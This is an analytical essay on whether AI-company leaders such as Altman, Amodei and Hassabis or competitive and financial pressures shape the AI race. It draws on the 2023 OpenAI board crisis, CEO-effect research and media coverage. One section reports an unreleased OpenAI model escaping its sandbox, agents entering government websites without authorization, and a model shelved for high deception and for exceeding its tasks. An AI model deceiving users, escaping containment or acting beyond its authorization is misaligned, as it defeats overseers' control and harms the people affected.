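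By the usual count, 745 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs, so the threat was easy to carry out. They also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

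The settlement gave something to both sides. D'Angelo kept his seat, and two outsiders joined him: Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. In a message to staff published by OpenAI, he welcomed Microsoft as a non-voting observer on the board and boasted that the company had not lost a single employee.

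WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review. According to that summary, the firm concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That wording leaves open whether his conduct justified removal, since a board can have good reason to dismiss someone it is not obliged to dismiss. The committee that oversaw the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

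The review also found that the dismissal did not arise from concern about product safety or the pace of development. This contradicts a popular story that cautious directors tried to stop a reckless executive. Some early reports linked the dismissal to alarm about a research project called Q*, and Altman's allies blamed people worried about AI destroying humanity. Mowshowitz, who shares that worry, thinks the allies' story was false and the board acted because of ordinary managerial misconduct. Several complaints did concern safety approvals, but the directors objected to what Altman had told them about the approvals. They could have done so without believing that GPT-4 was dangerous or that OpenAI was moving too fast.

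### Altman's conduct

Hagey, Hao, and Farrow and Marantz attribute the crisis mainly to Altman's character. In their accounts, he misled people until they stopped trusting him, and outmanoeuvred them when they acted against him. Fortune (2025) cites Hao's reporting that Murati and Sutskever had doubts about his leadership.

The directors' loss of trust in Sam Altman is hard to improve on as an explanation of his dismissal. With the same investors, supplier and bylaws, OpenAI would have had no crisis in November 2023 if its directors had trusted its chief executive. Even a review commissioned by the board that had kept Altman in his job attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust.

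The memo's evidence is less independent than its length suggests. Sutskever acknowledged in his deposition that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He repeated her claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but did not ask the executive she had heard it from. He also did not speak to the company's lawyer about a claim that Altman had misreported the lawyer's advice on whether a new model needed a safety review. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me", he said, adding that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. But some of the most damaging complaints did not depend on Murati. Toner checked the safety approvals herself, and McCauley knew what she had and had not said about Toner.

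Altman's skill is a weaker explanation of his return. Farrow and Marantz describe him working from his home in San Francisco with Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, and insisting that the directors who had voted against him resign. But Murati and Sutskever, who knew the case against him best, both signed the letter within three days. Sutskever later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and did not say that Altman had won him over. If the two still believed their accusations when they signed, Altman's charm cannot be the whole reason he returned.

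Mowshowitz also doubts that Altman handled the corporate politics well. The board had once had nine members, most of them loyal to him, and he let three allies leave without replacing them. A master of corporate politics would not have needed to win his job back. In Mowshowitz's view, Altman won because his opponents made poor decisions and because he was willing to let OpenAI collapse and they were not.

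### Microsoft's money

Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker explained the crisis differently in "Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech", published in MIT Technology Review on 5 December 2023, two weeks after Altman's return. Kak and Myers West lead the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded. Like Rikap, all three writers argued that AI start-ups depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for both computing power and access to customers. They thought the crisis had exposed this dependence. The Nation's *Silicon Landlords*, which discusses the article, likens the three companies to landlords.

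OpenAI depended on Microsoft's servers, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing them would effectively paralyse the company's work. Microsoft's job offer made matters worse for the directors, because researchers who left could carry on with much the same work using Microsoft's computers and its privileged access to OpenAI's models. Some investors were also considering writing down their stakes to zero.

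However, if the investors had simply decided the matter, Altman should not have been dismissed. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, yet it reportedly learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported on Saturday evening that investors wanted Altman back, but the next day the board appointed Shear instead. The board gave way only after nearly the whole workforce had threatened in a letter to leave. Investors and employees wanted the same thing, so the letter doesn't prove that the investors were powerless, but their pressure had not been enough by itself.

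It is also not obvious that Microsoft needed Altman to return to OpenAI. Its shares fell by nearly 3% after the dismissal, then reached a record high after it announced that it was hiring him. If most of OpenAI's researchers had followed him, Microsoft would have gained a leading laboratory without buying one. Microsoft made the board's position hopeless by being prepared for either outcome, but this kind of power differs from the power to choose between them.

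Microsoft gained little formal power from the crisis. It had received no notice of the board's decision to remove Sam Altman, and afterwards it obtained only a non-voting board observer. Rikap argues in a study for Common Wealth that a supplier can steer a start-up without votes, which would explain why Microsoft's formal gain was so small. That may well be right, but her theory would have fitted just as well if Microsoft had obtained a voting seat.

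The financial account also doesn't easily explain why investors backed Altman in particular. An investor who cares only about returns should accept any chief executive who will deliver them, and Murati already led OpenAI's research and product teams. Investors presumably thought Altman was better at raising money, and they could see that the staff wanted him, but both reasons concern Altman himself and his relationships.

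### A board without a hold on its staff

Legal scholars tend to start with the board's powers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, takes its central idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who asked why public companies with a social purpose tend to lose it. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company, which it plans to make more profitable by polluting. Each shareholder has too few votes to affect the outcome, so each feels no responsibility for it and accepts the money, even if most would have preferred the company to stay clean. Directors who foresee this will pollute first, to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift", and their remedies take power away from shareholders.

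OpenAI's founders gave control to a non-profit board that had no shareholders and owed its duties to the charity's purpose, and investors agreed to a cap on their profits. But OpenAI needed scarce researchers and expensive computers, and it could not pay for either entirely in cash, so it gave employees and Microsoft a stake in its future profits. The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as a shareholder does, but unlike a shareholder, they can also cripple the company by leaving.

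On this account, the board should have been able to dismiss Altman but not to make the dismissal last, which is what happened. It also explains why the pressure that mattered came from the staff and the supplier together. Threatening to leave would have been riskier for employees with nowhere to go, and without them the supplier would have had computers but not the people who knew how to build the models.

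In May 2024 Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson in the Economist. They wrote that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure would be a model for others, but had concluded that a company cannot reliably govern itself under the pressure for profit. They wanted governments to regulate the industry. Their experience on the board makes them unusually good witnesses, but it also gives them a reason to prefer this explanation, because it attributes the board's failure to the pressure for profit rather than to any mistakes they made.

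The board also made mistakes. WilmerHale found that the directors acted in a hurry, gave important parties no notice, did not make a full inquiry and did not let Altman answer their concerns. They had not expected to destabilize the company. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The legal design made the board fragile, but it did not require the directors to stay silent. Directors with the same legal powers could have told Murati their reasons, secured her support and published a few examples of what Altman had done. Mowshowitz points out that protecting Murati as a source was no reason to keep the explanation from her.

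The Harvard chapter says it can only speculate about the employees' motives. The share sale eventually closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so many of them had a great deal to lose. They may also have signed out of loyalty, because their colleagues were signing, or because the board had publicly accused a man they liked and refused to give details. Sutskever held shares and signed the letter, but he said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing them. He still owned a stake when he testified, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Money would look less important if it turned out that recent recruits with almost no shares signed as quickly as employees with valuable ones.

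The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman. They had no shares to lose, and on Monday evening they still had every legal power they had used on Friday. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her remark shocked many people, but it follows fairly directly from a charter that put humanity's interests above the company's survival. If the directors had held firm, however, the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, with no non-profit board above them, and the directors might have been left in control of a company with no staff.

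The board had also briefly considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. According to Sutskever, Toner told the board about the proposal that weekend, but Sutskever did not know which side had suggested it. Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement on a call with the board but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive. A merger would have reduced the number of leading laboratories, which usually makes the race safer in the 2013 model. If most of OpenAI's staff had left for Microsoft, however, there would have been as many competitors as before.

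### Another leader, or other money

A less persuasive chief executive would probably not have been restored. Employees showed no comparable attachment to Altman's replacements. Dozens announced they were leaving when the board replaced Murati with Shear, but the letter that followed called for Altman's return, and Murati signed it. OpenAI's finances did not require Altman personally. He wrote on his return that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me", and Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI could easily have continued under someone else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it.

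OpenAI's finances explain why the staff were alarmed and why their alarm was so dangerous to the board. With a share sale pending, employees might have revolted against any sudden and unexplained dismissal. But if they had wanted only to protect their shares, they should have been willing to accept a competent successor, a clear explanation and a promise that the sale would go ahead. They demanded Altman's return instead because of their relationship with him.

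Journalists compared Altman to Steve Jobs, who lost a struggle for control of Apple in 1985 and did not return for more than a decade. Jobs was also exceptionally persuasive, but Apple earned its own income, and no partner was ready to provide computers and jobs for his supporters. A single case with so many differences proves little, but it suggests that Altman benefited from his circumstances as well as his talents.

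If OpenAI had had the same chief executive but a large endowment, its own data centres and employees on ordinary salaries, Altman's admirers could still have left, since the head of Salesforce was also offering to match their pay. But they would have left their computers and models behind, and would have had no share sale to protect. The directors could probably have waited for tempers to cool and hired replacements. It is much less clear that such a company would have been at the frontier in 2023. OpenAI had given Microsoft and its own employees a stake in its profits because it could not otherwise pay for what it needed. If its board could have fully controlled it, OpenAI might have been too small for the board's decisions to have much effect on the AI race.

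We can't tell from either of these changes whether OpenAI would have slowed down without Altman. The board did not dismiss him for going too fast, and it first replaced him with the executive who was already running research and products. Its next choice, Shear, had said earlier that year that he favoured slowing AI development, but when he accepted the job he made clear that he wanted to keep commercializing OpenAI's models and had the board's support to do so. He was trying to calm a workforce that was about to leave, so his statement is poor evidence of what he would have done in a year, but decent evidence of how quickly a new leader would have met the same pressures.

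Altman's victory then changed the company's structure. Mowshowitz argues that the board's right to dismiss him now means very little in practice, and that most of OpenAI's strongest researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, left after the crisis. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) sees little chance of another such dismissal, because the non-profit board has new members who put more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors. That pressure is partly the result of Altman's success in getting his job back, though someone who studied OpenAI's governance in 2026 without knowing its history might describe it as an impersonal feature of the company.

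### What the Musk trial decided

Musk's suit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and several participants in the crisis testified under oath. Toner said in video testimony that the board had no single cause for dismissing Altman but had seen "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had also discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". She was therefore involved well before the board made her interim chief executive.

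Altman rejected the description, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The court also saw messages from his brief time out of office, in which he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she replied "Sam this is very bad". The testimony confirmed that the board had received the accusations and that the accusers had believed them. It did not establish that each accusation was true, since Altman denied the general charge and the trial was about something else.

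Altman testified that OpenAI's founders had once asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died, and that Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Altman said they had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI. That principle would also justify a board with the power to dismiss Altman, and Toner complained that he resisted such a board.

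Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion when the company was worth $852 billion. At the price of the share sale planned in 2023, the same fraction would have been worth about $3 billion, though his share may have changed since. This gives some idea of what the Harvard chapter means by a superstakeholder. But Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal, before Microsoft had offered him a job, so he was apparently willing to risk much of that fortune out of loyalty or anger.

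On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own decision the same day and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Associated Press, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). The court also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

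The court therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity, and it was not asked whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. A ruling on the merits would have depended on whether their early communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, and whether OpenAI's later restructuring had violated it. Such a ruling would not have shown whether Altman had lied to directors. He might also have won even if the time limit had not applied. Goldman quotes a Fortune colleague who wrote during the first week of the trial that most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak.

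## How much difference does the person in charge make?

We can't observe how OpenAI would have developed under a different chief executive, but economists have studied thousands of ordinary companies whose leaders moved, fell ill or died. These events help to separate the leader's effect from the company's. The results suggest that leaders matter, though researchers disagree about how much. Hardly any of the evidence concerns the kind of decision that makes an AI race dangerous.

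### Executives who move, fall ill or die

A company may do well because it has a good leader, or a mediocre leader may have got a job at a good company. To tell these apart, Bertrand and Schoar (*Managing with Style*, 2003) followed just over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more American companies between 1969 and 1999. They estimated what each company would normally do in a given year from its own average, the state of the economy and figures such as its size and cash flow, then checked whether departures from that estimate followed a manager from one employer to the next.

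Bertrand and Schoar studied managers who moved from one company to another and found that the individual manager made a difference to many company decisions. Adding managers' identities to the statistical model raised the share of variation it could explain by more than four percentage points on average, and by about 11 for acquisitions. The typical company bought 0.7 other companies a year. A manager in the top quarter for acquisitions added about 0.44 to that figure, and one in the bottom quarter subtracted about 0.49. Bertrand and Schoar also reran the analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years early. The pattern almost vanished, so these companies had probably not changed course before the new manager arrived.

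But companies don't hire at random, and the two economists said they were not estimating a causal effect. A board that wants its company to expand may look for an executive known for buying companies. He then carries out the expansion, and a biographer traces it to his temperament, although the board would have hired someone like him if it hadn't hired him.

*Revisiting managerial "style"* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) also challenges the statistics. It tried to repeat the original study and mostly got weaker results. It then assigned managers at random to companies where they had never worked, and these imaginary careers generally explained company policy as well as the real ones did. Some of the "style" in the original study may therefore be noise.

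Studying illness avoids the problem of hiring, because the company keeps the same chief executive and only his attendance changes. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched Danish hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 companies from 1996 to 2012. A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay cut operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went into hospital. A failing company might make its chief executive ill, so the researchers repeated the test using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress. They also repeated it with the deadliest diseases, because few people would delay treatment for those until work was quieter. The results held in both tests.

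This is good evidence that somebody has to do the job, but much weaker evidence that one person would do it differently from another, since a company could suffer from its leader's absence even if every candidate were identical. Studying what happens when a leader dies comes closer to the comparison founder-centred writers need, because the company has to find someone else. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied how share prices reacted when chief executives died. They concluded that chief executives are important but that many of them reduce the value of their companies, and that a company's value tends to rise when an old chief executive dies.

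Founders may matter more than hired managers. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide examined the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs and found that the larger startups lost about 60% of their sales on average. They attribute the loss to something special about the entrepreneur rather than to the disruption of a handover. The finding probably applies better to OpenAI in 2016, when it was a small group of researchers with famous backers, than to OpenAI today, which investors value at more than a trillion dollars.

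### How much of it is luck?

Researchers have also estimated how much of the variation in companies' profits goes with the identity of the chief executive, usually putting it near 15%. In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza argued that most of this was luck. As Quigley and Graffin (2017) describe in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, he replaced every company's return on assets, its profit relative to what it owns, with a random number and repeated the usual calculation. Chief executives still seemed to explain 13.3% of the variation, because most of them serve for only a few years, which is too short for good and bad luck to cancel out. The real data gave 17.7%, so Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

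Quigley and Graffin replied that a calculation that includes thousands of chief executives will always appear to explain something. They applied the standard correction for this, then tried multilevel modelling, which accounts for chief executives being grouped within companies, and companies within industries.

| Calculation | Share attributed to chief executives, real data | Share attributed to them, random data |
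|---|---|---|
| Fitza, 2014 | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, with the correction | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel modelling | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Their reply seems to answer the objection based on random numbers, but Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, responded that under any method the effect is almost indistinguishable from chance once chance is modelled more realistically. Real luck often lasts. If a company happens to sell what a boom requires, several good years under one chief executive will look just like skill, especially to people who already tend to overrate leaders.

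Even the lower figure from 2014, 4% of the variation, is not trivial. In Quigley and Graffin's data, it would correspond to a typical difference between chief executives of about 1.6 percentage points in return on assets, while 22% corresponds to about 3.7 points. The average company's return on assets was around 4.6%.

None of these studies measured how hastily companies acted or how much they cared about safety. They also compare companies after removing effects common to the year and the industry, so they cannot detect a pressure that acts on every company at once. If competition made all AI companies release models twice as fast, the change would count as an industry effect, however much the leaders still differed. Leaders could therefore have a large effect on which company wins a race even if they have very little effect on whether the race happens.

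### Companies that held back

In 2026, three AI companies each held back a model they could have sold, or did something similar, which suggests that competition leaves AI companies some choice.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, but did not offer it to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others would get access first, so they could test their own products before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised these and other participants $100 million of free use. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026), an independent programmer with no obvious reason to flatter the company, wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

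Anthropic gave up two months of sales to everyone else. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, for general use. Even then it could not easily meet demand: Quartz (2026) reported that it would let subscribers in by stages, and that from 23 June they would have to pay with credits until supply caught up. A company that is short of computers loses less by turning customers away. Anthropic also had time to wait, since the research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. And a wave of attacks using its product could have ruined Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful company. Amodei may well have chosen caution because he believes in it, but a cynic in his place would also have had good reasons to choose it.

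OpenAI's restraint is more surprising, given what Altman's biographers say about him. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September it again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

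Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI commercially, but probably only modestly. The company had something new to sell, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month, followed by two more models (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). An agent that deceives its user is also a bad product, so even a company with no interest in humanity's future might refuse to ship one.

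Other pressures also pushed OpenAI toward caution. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links the company's new caution to resignations, public warnings from former researchers and a shortage of compute so acute that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training frees chips for customers, so a company short of compute gives up less by pausing. The government was also paying attention. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

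Altman was in charge both when OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 and when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. If his character is as fixed as Hagey thinks, it cannot by itself explain the difference. More likely, the evidence of danger had become harder to ignore, or ignoring it would have had worse consequences. If Farrow is right about Altman's habit of wanting what others want, the change is less surprising, because by then his staff, the public and the White House all wanted caution.

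Moonshot AI, the Beijing company, weakened a model instead of delaying it. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the company gave up about a sixth of the improvement. On 4 November it published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. Anthropic can refuse a suspicious customer, but Moonshot cannot control people who have downloaded its model, so it had to reduce the danger beforehand or accept it. Its practice of publishing weights explains the decision to weaken the model well, whoever runs the company. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka reported that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the models anyone can download on an independent index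 of general ability.

So each company held back something it could spare. A leader can still deserve credit for a precaution that required little sacrifice if others would have skipped it, but such precautions provide little evidence of how far character can resist competition. Letting a rival stay ahead for a year against investors' wishes would be much stronger evidence, and none of these leaders did that.

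### Different leaders, similar companies

Amodei helped found a company that was meant to behave differently from OpenAI, and Musk accused OpenAI in court of betraying a charity. Yet both men have since taken their own AI businesses to the stock market, and they pay for compute in much the same way as Altman.

Their promises have grown more alike too. When Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In the third version, published in February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It separated its own commitments from the measures it thought the whole industry should adopt, and promised regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest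 protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were rushing ahead.

OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, to state that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2025, Google had withdrawn its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis had reportedly insisted on a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind to Google, but he was one of the two executives who signed the explanation for the change. It referred to global competition for leadership in AI.

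Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have very different temperaments, yet their companies all loosened promises and mentioned competitors when they did so. This suggests that character was not the main cause, because the changes would then have been concentrated in the company whose leader had the worst reputation for keeping his word. Anthropic's change is the strongest evidence for this, because its founders had left OpenAI partly over what happened to a written safeguard.

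However, the convergence is less complete than the documents suggest. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview only six weeks after weakening its policy, though nothing in the market required it to. A company can evidently loosen its promises and still show restraint, so a policy's wording is a poor measure of conduct. The companies' similar explanations could also reflect a shared excuse as easily as a shared pressure, since each company can point to competitors and none has to prove that keeping its promise would have ruined it.

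These leaders may also behave alike because they belong to one small circle with the same ideas about the future. Several of them were once colleagues at OpenAI, and the American labs constantly recruit from one another.

Chinese companies offer a way to test this, since their founders took no part in those friendships and feuds and answer to a different government. Moonshot and Z.AI still rush to release one major model after another, as the American companies do. If the race depended mainly on the relations between Altman, Musk and Hassabis, these companies should have faced less pressure to keep up.

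The test has limits. Chinese companies joined the race after ChatGPT had shown how much demand there was, so their behaviour is better evidence about what keeps the race going than about what began it. A few people in California could have started a race that would now continue without them. Quigley et al. (2021) report growing evidence that a chief executive's effect depends on the country, so general research on chief executives may not apply equally in China and America. Chinese companies may also face pressures that American ones do not, such as their government's wish for a domestic industry, in which case similar conduct would have partly different causes.

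### Who can dismiss whom

The same person can matter more in one company than in another. The Danish study found large effects in family firms and in firms without boards, where fewer people can overrule the chief executive. It also found large effects in fast-growing companies and in industries with highly educated staff, which describes frontier AI companies well. *Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar. Managers have limited attention and devote it to what they already understand. In a complicated environment, this turns small differences in expertise into large differences in what companies do, whereas a simpler environment reduces those differences.

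Legal control varies widely among AI companies. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a special class of shares with ten votes each, which gave them about 51% of the votes at the end of 2023 although they owned far less of the company. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta through a similar arrangement. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but in practice they could not keep him out. Anthropic's founders gave the right to choose a majority of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

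The attention journalists give each man does not match his power under these arrangements. Hassabis is the hero of a long biography, but he worked for Pichai, and Page and Brin, two founders with no executive title, can outvote Pichai. If they decided that Google should slow down, they could replace every director who disagreed, which neither Hassabis nor Pichai could do.

Zuckerberg can defy investors because he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. In 2022 Meta's virtual reality division lost more than $13 billion and the company's share price fell by almost two-thirds, yet he kept spending more than shareholders wanted. A hired chief executive would probably have had to stop or leave. Zuckerberg's spending also shows that founders with secure control are not always cautious.

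Voting control has made no obvious difference to the pace of investment in AI. Founders hold most of the votes at Google and Meta, while no single person does at Amazon or Microsoft. In Fitzgerald's forecasts for 2026, Google and Meta will together spend between $330 billion and $350 billion, and Amazon and Microsoft about $390 billion. All four have raised their spending steeply. Four companies are too few to prove much, and they differ in other ways. But if nervous shareholders were the main reason for the haste, Google and Meta should be investing at a clearly slower pace, because their founders can outvote the other shareholders.

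One explanation is that votes protect a founder from other owners, but not from researchers resigning or customers leaving. Another is that the founders want to win. The difference matters for blame. Tegmark's argument that a chief executive who paused alone would lose the job may be a reasonable defence of Pichai, but it does not cover Page, Brin or Zuckerberg, who could let a competitor get ahead and still be in control.

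## Why does so much AI reporting centre on founders?

Larry Page has more say over Google's AI than Demis Hassabis, but Hassabis talked to his biographer at length, and Page rarely gives interviews. Reporters depend on what people will tell them and what they can find in documents, and in the AI industry both have lent themselves to stories about a few individuals. Editors like such stories, and so do companies when they are flattering.

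### Interviews, memos and exhibits

AI companies keep most of their contracts and research plans secret, so an interview is often the easiest way to report on them, and the company usually offers its chief executive. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a conversation about building a consumer technology company, the interviewer asked why Altman had started OpenAI "at a personal level", adding that he meant "the Sam Altman reason". Altman replied that creating AGI and making it a force for good would be one of the most exciting and positive things anybody could do. Only Altman could have answered that question, but readers would have learned more about the pressures on OpenAI from an interview with whoever negotiated its contract with Microsoft.

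Two books published on the same day in May 2025 suggest how access can affect reporting. Altman, his family and his friends talked to Keach Hagey for *The Optimist*, but OpenAI did not give Karen Hao similar access for *Empire of AI*. It had let her into its office in 2019 for a profile in MIT Technology Review, which was critical. The Economist described Hagey's book as more or less the authorised version, though not a hagiography, and thought that the lack of access gave Hao's "more bite".

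Access to Altman helped Hagey paint a vivid portrait of him, but it may also have made her somewhat indulgent. In The Economist's view, she explains away some of his behaviour as a dislike of conflict and the ordinary haste of Silicon Valley. Hao didn't get Altman's side of the story, but she also didn't need to keep him talking, and she gave much of her book to people outside the company. Both books recount the same doubts about his honesty, so access seems to have affected each writer's sympathies and choice of subject more than the facts she reported. Two books can't establish that, though, and Hao might have written much the same book with Altman's help.

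Leaked memos and court papers also tend to be about individuals. Sutskever wrote his memo to persuade directors to dismiss Altman, so it is about Altman. Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Greg Brockman by name, and the trial made their private messages public. Share sales can make contracts public too. Anthropic had to disclose its obligations to cloud companies because it was selling shares to the public, and journalists could then write about its computing bills without focusing on a person. The mix of stories therefore depends partly on which documents the law requires to be made public. If that is right, OpenAI's own share sale should lead to more articles about its contracts, regardless of what Altman is doing at the time.

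Leaders also speak for their companies in writing. Dario Amodei published Anthropic's plan for pacing AI under his own name and on his own website, so reporters almost had to present company policy as his personal opinion.

Some companies now have friendly outlets of their own. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* describes a group of podcasts that industry insiders make for one another. OpenAI bought one of them, TBPN, in the spring of 2026 for more than $100 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI startups, produces another. An executive who can talk to sympathetic hosts presumably needs newspapers less and can be choosier about which reporters to speak to.

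These shows can also make a critic the story. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On *All-In*, a podcast hosted by four venture capitalists, one host wondered whether Coxon was "a rogue agent". The question shifted attention from whether Coxon had described his colleagues' beliefs correctly to his motives.

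### The demand for protagonists

Time magazine has built its best-known issue around individuals since the 1920s. Its Person of the Year for 2025 was "the Architects of AI". One of the two covers showed eight of them sitting on a steel beam high above a city, in imitation of a famous 1932 photograph of anonymous ironworkers having lunch over Manhattan. The eight were Altman, Musk, Hassabis, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. By including the chipmakers, Time acknowledged that compute matters, but it still represented compute through individuals. It could have chosen the technology instead, as it did when it gave the honour for 1982 to the personal computer.

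Short articles rely on protagonists even more than magazine covers do. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), published during the Musk trial, explained OpenAI's origins in a few lines, saying Musk was "obsessed" with the idea of Hassabis and his bosses dominating AI. Readers can grasp that at once, but explaining why a laboratory needed Google's computers takes several paragraphs.

Opponents of the industry also rely on famous names. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public half the stock of the largest AI companies. He argued that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, but he still made the point by naming two rich men, saying that AI was not an idea that "just popped into Mark Zuckerberg's head or Elon Musk's imagination" (Wilkins, 2026, *Sanders Introduces Bill to ‘Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs’ Via 50% Public Stake*).

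It is hard to know how much of the focus on founders comes from editors, because newsrooms seldom publish their reasons for choosing a story. Older storytelling habits do seem to shape AI coverage. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared news from different regions and found that North American articles about AI placed unusual emphasis on caution. Much of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how negative the articles were, and North American news was also more negative in articles where AI was not the main subject. The habit of building stories around a protagonist could also predate AI, but the study did not test that.

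### Who gets quoted

Researchers have tried to measure AI coverage through content analysis, sorting articles by fixed rules and counting the results. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, and industry supplied almost twice as many sources as universities did.

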